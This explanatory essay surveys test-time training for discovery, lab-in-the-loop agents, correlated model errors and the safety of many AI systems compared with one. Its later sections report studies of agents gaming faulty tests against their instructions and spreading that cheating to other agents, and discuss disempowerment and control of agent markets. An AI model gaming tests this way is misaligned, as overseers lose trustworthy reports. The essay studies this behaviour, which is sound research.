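Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, including Choi and Guestrin, built TTT-Discover on this principle (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026). Earlier systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, showed a frozen model its best past attempts and asked for better ones. TTT-Discover also uses test-time training, so the model's weights change as it works on the problem.

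The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 117 billion weights. In each round, the program picks eight earlier solutions and the model writes 64 new attempts from each, making 512. A computer scores them all, and the program uses the scores to update a low-rank add-on to the model. After 50 rounds, the model has made 25,600 attempts. The researchers ran the training on Thinking Machines' Tinker service and estimated the cost at about $500 per problem, or 2 cents per attempt, not including the computers that test the attempts.

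Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. TTT-Discover instead raises this quantity:

*J = ln( average of e^(β × score) )*

Here *e* is about 2.718, and β (beta) controls how much the best scores count. Suppose a cautious approach always scores 6, and a risky one scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The averages are 6 and 1, so ordinary training favours the cautious approach. With β at 1, *J* is 6 for the cautious approach and about 7.7 for the risky one, so TTT-Discover favours the risky one. With β at 0.1, the figures are 0.6 and about 0.16, so it favours the cautious one.

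A high β made training unstable early on, while a low β left the model little to learn from later, when improvements were small. The program therefore sets β separately for each starting solution, which limits how much a few lucky attempts can influence an update.

It also has to decide which earlier solutions to build on:

*priority = best score reached from the solution + c × P × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n)*

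*P* is larger for solutions that rank higher, *T* counts all the times the program has built on any solution, *n* counts the times it has built on this one or its descendants, and *c* controls how much the program explores. If *T* is 99, an unused solution gets a bonus of 10 × *c* × *P*, while one the program has used nine times gets a tenth of that. The bonus therefore leads the program to try promising solutions it has neglected.

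### The results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they tried. The table gives the main ones, with the direction of a better score in brackets.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
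| GPU code on an Nvidia A100, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| GPU code on an Nvidia H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
| Cleaning up cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

In the Erdős problem, which dates from 1955, the numbers from 1 to 2*n* are split into two equal groups, and each number in the second group is subtracted from each number in the first. The aim is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give a difference of −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences. Under the best possible split, the count of the most common difference, divided by *n*, approaches a constant as *n* grows. Nobody knows the constant's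 exact value, but each better construction lowers the upper limit on it.

TTT-Discover lowered that limit by 0.000048, which is 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human record. The gain is small, but anyone can check it by evaluating the function the system found. Learning doesn't account for all of the gain, because the best of 25,600 independent attempts sampled from the same model without training reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve.

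The GPU task was to speed up an operation used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. On an A100 chip, TTT-Discover's code ran in less than half the time of the best human entry, even though its training used timings only from an H100. The competition's organisers judged its strategy similar to the best human one but better executed. They also warned that its use of less precise numbers might cause problems in full-scale work. On a second GPU task, the system did not beat the top human entry.

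The researchers entered both programming contests after they had ended, so the first places are hypothetical. In the fishing-net contest, where the goal is a net that catches as many target points as possible, the system started from another AI's program that would have come fifth. The system beat the human winner by 65 points out of about 567,000.

In biology, the system improved software that cleans up measurements of gene activity in single cells, where the equipment misses many of the molecules. It developed its method on pancreas data, and the method did better than the existing software on two other datasets. But OpenEvolve, which searches with a frozen model, scored 0.70 on the dataset in the table, so training added only 0.01. Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result, cautioned that a better score on such a benchmark may not lead to new biological insights.

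### How much the learning added

The researchers reran the H100 task with parts of the method switched off. The best human code took 1,371 microseconds.

| Updated the weights | Built on earlier solutions | Fastest code (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Saving good solutions and building on them gave most of the speed-up, and a team could do that with a rented model. Training did not help on its own, but combined with saved solutions it took the system past the human record. The unusual training objective also mattered, since ordinary training on the average score gave a best time of 1,986, hardly better than no training. Each figure is the best result from a run, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not the ones described here.

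This partly supports Noeri's claim about affordable search. The price is low, but a model with 117 billion weights is small only compared with the largest ones. The researchers also tried the smaller Qwen3-8B on the mathematics problems. It slightly beat AlphaEvolve's original result on the first autocorrelation problem, with 1.50525 against 1.50530, but its 0.380932 on the Erdős problem was worse than the human record. Neither result was close to the larger model's.

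The result gives a team little reason to own the trained model. Once the system finds faster code, the team can keep the code and discard the add-on, so the system doesn't get better at research from one project to the next.

### Problems with no partial credit

TTT-Discover works only with a graded score. Code that takes 1,900 microseconds scores higher than code that takes 2,000, so the model can improve in small steps. But a proof is either valid or invalid, so if all 512 attempts in a round fail, they all score zero and the model gets no information about which came closest.

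A stronger model helps a great deal in that situation, because training can build on a rare success only after the first one occurs. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 25,600 attempts is then about 2.5 per cent. If a stronger model has a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt, that figure rises to 92 per cent.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published that month, the models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version in the language Lean followed the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, one of them about how little room it takes to turn a needle. It is much deeper than a numerical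 improvement in the fourth decimal place, and it makes it hard to believe that small models can already do everything in mathematics that large ones can.

The proof doesn't show how large a model it required. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its leading closed models, and much of their strength may come from training and from the amount of work they do on each problem. One success with a large model also doesn't prove that a smaller one would fail. A fair comparison would give both models the same budget and count the tokens, failed runs and human help as well as the final proof.

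Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important direction for future work is problems with rare or all-or-nothing rewards. Hübotter's self-distillation method might help because it lets a model learn from error messages as well as scores, and Lean reports where a proof fails. But a message that identifies a faulty line doesn't necessarily show whether the idea behind the proof was good.

### When each test is an experiment

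TTT-Discover also depends on fast tests. It gave each mathematics program up to ten minutes to run and could run many at once. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts such problems with biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. For the same reason, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first.

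In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers and a Stanford geneticist asked AI agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a protein. The laboratory made about 1,000 designs at a time, mixed them with protein fixed to magnetic beads, pulled out the beads and read the DNA that had stuck. A round cost about $3 per design and took about 10 days, compared with three to six weeks for proteins, which cells have to produce first.

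Even with aptamers, TTT-Discover's 50 rounds would take 500 days, and its 25,600 tests would cost about $77,000. With proteins, the rounds would take roughly three to six years. A laboratory system therefore has to learn far more from each round.

The agents had three rounds. Their targets were thrombin, a clotting protein with well-known aptamers, and myoglobin, a muscle protein with no well-known aptamers to copy. A "hit" is a new design that bound the target significantly better than it bound bare beads.

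| Round | Thrombin hits (%) | Myoglobin hits (%) | Myoglobin binders that bound nothing else tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 26.0 | 3.7 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 42.1 | 33.5 | 72.4 |

For the second round on myoglobin, the agents favoured G-quadruplexes, compact DNA structures that seemed to bind well. The share of the whole pool that stuck to the myoglobin beads at least moderately rose from 6.5 to 12.4 per cent, so by that measure the system was improving. But tests showed binding to other proteins as well, which an analysis agent traced to the G-quadruplexes, and the third round concentrated on other shapes.

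A system trained only on the first measurement would probably have gone on making stickier DNA. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that a physical test is generally a stronger check than a model's own judgement, but such a test can detect only what its instruments measure. Noeri's customers in science would need experiments designed to expose false successes, and somebody would have to know which ones were likely.

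The rise in hit rates shouldn't all be credited to learning. The researchers used Google's AI Co-Scientist for the first round and switched to more specialised agents for the next two. The hit rate for thrombin also started at zero because a design fault made the ends of the strands pair with the middle. The entirely new thrombin binders were weak. They reached half of their full binding only at concentrations above 1,000 nanomolar, compared with 25 to 133 nanomolar for improved versions of known aptamers.

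A computer model that predicted binding accurately would remove the wait. Cutts and colleagues tested twelve measures from nine programs on the third-round myoglobin designs. They scored each measure by the chance that it would rank a random hit above a random miss, so a coin toss would score 0.50. Most scored close to that or below it. The best scored 0.76, but it measured how cleanly the DNA folded and took no account of the protein. TTT-Discover could have run against any of these programs at little expense, but it might have found 25,600 designs that scored well only because of the program's errors.

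Other groups have built systems that feed experimental results back to the AI, but for different problems. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, which couples AI design of therapeutic peptides (short protein fragments) to robotic synthesis and testing. The most advanced tests of its designs used organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from patients' cells. *KI-Wissenschaftler stellt eigenständig biologische Hypothesen auf und testet sie im Labor* reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built an AI scientist that plans and evaluates its own experiments on baker's yeast. Noeri has not announced any laboratory results of its own.

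A better model can be worth a much higher price when its designs have to be tested in a laboratory. If each test costs $3, getting 400 hits takes 2,000 designs and $6,000 with a model that has a 20 per cent hit rate, but 1,000 designs and $3,000 with one that has a 40 per cent rate. A team would therefore save money overall if the better model cost less than $3,000 more.

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A model that made hypotheses ten times easier to generate would lengthen that backlog. These researchers would gain more from a system that learned which experiments were worth running.

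### What Anthropic found with a general model

The large developers are also moving into laboratory research. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a research group and laboratory that the company had set up that year. The discovery of CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, began when someone noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wants to see whether general AI models can make such discoveries more systematically.

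*Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents worked through more than 200,000 DNA sequences and found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers then tested it in the laboratory, but its function was still unknown when Anthropic announced it in September. Anthropic said its scientists gave only high-level direction.

CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. The dispute weakens the case as evidence of what the agents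 can do unaided, and it gives research teams a practical reason to want a model on their own machines.

The search gives little evidence of how large a model such work needs. Anthropic said the search took 21 hours, which is about 20,000 agent-hours if all the agents ran throughout, or roughly ten sequences per agent per hour. A cheap model might have done the first sorting and passed the odd cases to a stronger one, much as an orchestrator could divide the insurer's claims. Recognising that a strange repeat deserved attention may have needed broad biological knowledge, which favours a large general model, but settling that would require rerunning the search with different models.

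Anthropic's approach doesn't fit neatly on one side of Noeri's argument either. Anthropic develops general models, but its group also gives Claude specialised training in biology, as well as running experiments. The approaches differ in how much access other scientists get. A university team can download gpt-oss-120b, run the published TTT-Discover code and check the records itself. It would have to ask a company for access before repeating a discovery made with a model kept in-house.

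## Whether many AI systems are safer than one

Many AI systems can catch each other's mistakes, and they make it harder for one company or government to control everybody's AI. But the models now on sale make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect. Having more owners also makes misuse harder to prevent.

### Owners, models and values

Noeri's mission combines three kinds of plurality. The founders want AI to have many owners and take many forms, and the company also writes on its homepage that "our differences are the source of our collective intelligence", referring to differences in people's values and ways of thinking.

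These kinds of plurality can occur separately. Twenty insurers could each own a copy of the same model, or a single developer could sell twenty very different ones. One model might be able to produce arguments from many moral viewpoints, while twenty models trained to satisfy the same kind of manager might all reflect the same viewpoint. So evidence for one kind isn't evidence for the others.

### Different models, same mistakes

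Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

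When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time in the larger group of models, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

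More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. In the smaller group, an average pair from different developers agreed on about 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong. That rises to an estimated 74 per cent or so if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. This makes another leading model less useful to a company that wants a second opinion. But some of the agreement may be harmless, because tests like these contain a few wrong official answers, and two good models that both give the right answer to those questions will both be marked wrong.

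Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all twenty used one model and ranked people identically, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If the firms' rankings were random and unrelated, only 0.3 per cent would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none, far fewer than with one shared model but far more than with unrelated rankings. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, which different models ought to agree on.

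This changes the sums for the twenty insurers facing a new kind of fraud. With a 10 per cent miss rate and independent errors, the chance that all twenty miss it is practically zero. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that the fraud falls in a blind spot all the models share. Then:

*chance that all miss it = s + (1 − s) × uⁿ*

Here *s* is the chance of hitting the shared blind spot, *n* is the number of insurers, and *u* is each insurer's chance of missing the fraud otherwise. To keep each insurer's total miss rate at 10 per cent, *u* has to be about 5.3 per cent. The chance that every insurer misses the fraud is then 10 per cent with one model, 5.3 per cent with two and 5 per cent with twenty, so the second model brings nearly all the benefit.

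### Different models, same ideas

Jiang, Chai, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same problem in questions with no right answer. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from people's conversations with a chatbot and had more than 70 models each answer 100 of those requests, 50 times per request. Software then scored how similar the answers were, with scores close to 1 for answers that mean nearly the same thing.

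For 79 per cent of the requests, repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps.

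This seems awkward for Noeri, since one of its founders helped show that many models can still produce few distinct ideas. That finding could also be read as a reason to found the company, if models trained on private work turn out to differ more from one another than general models do.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests as a baseline, and these scored only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity. But two answers to the same request are bound to look similar, because they share a subject and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers to the same request passed that mark two to three times as often, so some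 sameness remains, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

Neither study asked people to do the same task. If 1,250 people each wrote a metaphor about time, many would probably choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with fifteen newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river. But of the twelve topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. They also found that rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. A company that wants more ideas can therefore get some by rewording its requests to the model it already rents, at almost no cost.

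### Whether fine-tuning restores variety

Most companies that follow Noeri's advice will start from an open-weight model, and only a few developers release good ones. Schaeffer and colleagues counted metaphors with a measure called the effective number, which also works for counting base models:

*effective number = e^(−Σ p × ln p)*

Here *p* is the share of companies using each base model, and Σ sums over the base models. If twenty insurers each used a different base model, the effective number would be 20. If eighteen used the same model and the other two each used a model no other insurer used, it would be about 1.5.

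Fine-tuning would have to make the systems' mistakes differ more. Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same basic architecture agreed on their errors about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for developer, size and accuracy. A more direct example comes from two of Meta's Llama models. One reads only text, while the other also reads images, and Meta seems to have built the second from a close relative of the first. They gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both missed, so learning to read images had hardly changed the second model's mistakes on text.

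Methods that prevent forgetting may make this worse. Low-rank add-ons and self-distillation keep a model close to its original behaviour, so they probably preserve its blind spots as well as its abilities.

Private records should still make the models differ somewhat. Two insurers with different rules on old chips would end up with models that treat the same windscreen differently. But no insurer's records would include a new kind of fraud, so each model would have to rely on its base training, which is where the models are most alike. Noeri could test this fairly easily by fine-tuning copies of one model on several customers' records, with their permission, and comparing the copies' mistakes on cases that none of them had seen. Meanwhile, an insurer that wants an independent second opinion should get it from a model with a different base.

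### Differing values

Much of Noeri's thinking seems to come from Choi's earlier research on pluralistic alignment. Developers usually train a model to give the answers people prefer on average. This works well for arithmetic, but not for deciding whether to report a friend who exaggerated an insurance claim.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen, Moore, Choi and colleagues, describes three ways a model could answer such a question. It could set out the range of reasonable answers. It could answer from a viewpoint the user chooses, such as a particular religion's. Or it could match a population's answers, so that if 70 per cent of people in a country would report the friend, the model would recommend it about 70 per cent of the time.

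One model could in principle do all of these, so a variety of values doesn't require a variety of models. But in *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, again including Choi, used several models. They connected a large general model to a group of small ones, each trained on text from a particular community. The large model could summarise the small models' comments, base its answer on one comment, or blend the models' predictions. If the system represented a community poorly, somebody could add a small model for that community without retraining the rest. This is close to Noeri's idea of many specialised AIs working together, except that each small model specialised in a point of view instead of a job.

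A study by Jiang and colleagues gives a reason to think ordinary training narrows values. They collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers, with 25 people judging each item, and the judges often disagreed. The automated scorers that developers use in training matched people's average ratings less closely when answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. If a scorer gives one of two equally good answers a higher score, the model will learn to keep giving that one.

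Giving companies their own models would replace the developer's preferences with each company's. That could add a wider range of values, but the twenty insurers all gain by paying out less, so their models may treat customers similarly. A mutual insurer or a consumer group with its own model would add more variety than another commercial insurer.

### The case for spreading power

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, makes a political argument for having many AI systems, one that doesn't depend on the systems making different mistakes. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) compares a single extremely powerful AI, kept safe by good design, with a world where almost everybody has access to strong AI and each system limits the others. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the second world but considers it safer, because some of the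 last century's worst catastrophes came from too much power in too few hands. He puts the burden of proof on those who favour a single AI, since the danger of concentrated power has a long history and runaway AI is still hypothetical.

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, thinks several competing developers of closed models are much safer than one, and that open-weight models add further protection. He also wants developers to use their AIs to check one another's models. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. He repeats an observation by the AI researcher Sébastien Krier that people from such backgrounds often fear concentrated power more than dispersed power.

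Cross-checking is a good idea, but it works less well when the systems make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the marker accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same developer. A checker with a different background is therefore more useful than one that is only more accurate.

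Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also argues against a single superintelligence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one enormously intelligent system. His reasoning resembles Naam's. He considers society robust because many people keep each other in check, and he thinks teams of AI agents could do the same.

But OpenAI could own every one of Altman's trillion AIs. They might also be copies of a few models, in which case they would share blind spots however many there were. Noeri's founders would presumably want more owners and more models as well as more AIs. Much of the dispute between Noeri and OpenAI is therefore about who should own the AIs, and each company sells the kind of ownership it recommends.

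Altman has used the same argument against Anthropic. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with Politico, he said it would be unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. He was explaining how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, so this is a rival's view of Anthropic's aims.

### More owners, more ways to go wrong

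Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open-weight models as the only kind that can truly be a user's property. It also points out that releasing the weights makes gatekeeping impossible, so criminals can use the models too. Both points follow from the fact that nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user, whether that user is the insurer or a gang of fraudsters.

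Small risks add up across many owners. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it, or of losing it to somebody who does. With *n* holders, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is:

*1 − 0.9999ⁿ*

For five holders this is 0.05 per cent, and for ten thousand it is 63 per cent. Naam would reply that ten thousand holders include many defenders, who can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. This is persuasive for software, where a company can repair a flaw within days of finding it, but much less so for an engineered disease, because people can't be protected that quickly.

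The calculation applies only to models that could cause a disaster, which a small model trained on windscreen claims could not. Most of what Noeri proposes therefore adds little to this risk. The largest open-weight models add more, but developers release those with or without Noeri. According to Naam's *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the best open-weight model in March 2026 was nearly as good as the best closed one from the previous December. If so, a few companies can keep dangerous abilities under their control for only a few months, but defenders could use that time to prepare.

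Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a model could pose a serious risk of extinction by itself, so his disagreement with supporters of tighter control is largely factual. Altman makes a similar distinction. According to Huxiu, he accepts some limited harm in exchange for freedom but no risk of catastrophe, so he supports testing the most advanced models and opposes licences for those a generation or two behind. But that threshold rises as the best models improve, and a model a generation behind today's best may be more capable than anything that worried people two years ago.

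Many systems are also harder to repair. If researchers find a way to trick a rented model into approving false claims, its developer can fix the flaw once for every customer. If ten thousand companies have trained their own versions, each has to learn of the problem, fix its copy and test it again, and some won't. But an attacker who finds a weakness in the rented model can use it against every customer until the developer notices.

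Competition can also make companies less cautious. An insurer that stops having adjusters review payments can settle claims faster and charge less. Its rivals may then feel they have to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to keep the reviews. A single owner wouldn't face this pressure, but its customers would have nowhere else to go if it became careless. A legal minimum of human review would keep cautious insurers from being undercut, whether they owned their AI or rented it.

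### Losing influence without a takeover

Parekh argues that with billions of AIs in the world, any one of them would be as unlikely to take over as any one person. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize it, which could happen even if Parekh is right.

Their argument starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need fewer of these people, and their influence shrinks. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it. The losses also reinforce each other, since companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that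 favor AI, and AI that produces much of the news and entertainment can shape what voters want.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and have often been less accountable to them, though Norway shows that strong institutions can prevent this.

The best objection to both Naam's argument and Altman's is that AI could remove rulers' need for many people's cooperation, even if many companies and AIs still compete. That need is part of why plural societies have done well. Noeri might speed up its loss, since it helps companies turn their employees' knowledge into AI systems and so need those employees less. For example, twenty insurers could each own excellent AI and employ almost no adjusters.

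The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how far the process would go. People would still have votes and savings, and they could use AI to organise or scrutinise their governments. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people keep in each part of society, so that people can act before lost influence becomes too hard to recover. Noeri's customers could do a small version of this by tracking how often employees overrule the AI and whether doing so makes any difference.

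### How cheating spread between agents

Many AI systems are supposed to be safer than one partly because they check each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used seventeen experiments with 20,111 agents to test what happens when agents can see each other's work.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, as if a test of a calculator expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions were not to write code that dodged the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An honest agent could submit correct code, which would always fail the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the expected wrong answer.

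Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats (%) | One (%) | Three (%) |
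|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The rates in the first column are higher than expected partly because these agents had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, telling lone agents this in one sentence raised their rate of cheating to 44 per cent, even though their instructions still prohibited it.

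Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 cheat out of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it, though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. The record seems to have shown agents how to cheat as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed, and the reviewer removed only that suggestion.

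Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. On the first problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the next round and 30 per cent three rounds after that. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

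So a large number of agents doesn't guarantee independent judgement. But about 80 per cent of the agents in these experiments ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. That makes the results a better test of a world where most of Altman's trillion AIs are copies than of a world with many different models.

The cheat spread from one model to another. When Vaid showed other models code that a Luna agent had written, every OpenAI model tested became more likely to cheat, as did two small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed team might therefore contain some agents that refuse to cheat, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

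Separate ownership could stop cheating from spreading between companies, though Noeri's founders don't mention this. The cheating spread through shared records, and rival insurers don't normally show each other theirs. If one insurer's agents learned to skip a fraud check, the habit would probably stay inside that company. Noeri would weaken this barrier if it carried improvements from one customer to another, even if most of them were useful.

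Within a company, the timing of a warning matters a great deal. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The insurer would therefore check a sample of payments, in ways the agents can't see, before adding them to the record other agents learn from.

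### Rules for many agents

Companies' agents will also have to deal with each other. The insurer's agent might agree a price with a garage's agent, which orders a windscreen through a supplier's agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin, Krier and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence could first appear in a network like this, even if no single agent could do everything. If they are right, testing each agent separately could miss the abilities and dangers of the whole group.

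They propose having agents trade in controlled markets, with limits on what can pass between the market and the outside world. Each agent would have a lasting identity tied to a legally responsible owner, and a reputation based on its past behaviour. Auditors could inspect transaction records, and circuit breakers would halt trading when something unusual happened, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a sudden crash. For example, if garages' agents began raising their prices together, a circuit breaker could halt trading before thousands of insurers had paid the higher prices.

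Parts of the proposed design could backfire. Vaid's agents copied cheats more readily when the system had accepted those cheats, so a reputation score that rewarded accepted work could spread bad methods faster. The score would need to depend on later checks, such as whether the repaired windscreen leaked.

Somebody also has to run the market, and an operator that can identify every agent and halt all trading has the kind of power that Noeri and Naam want to avoid. Several competing markets under the same public rules would spread that power out, but agents might then move to whichever market checked them least.
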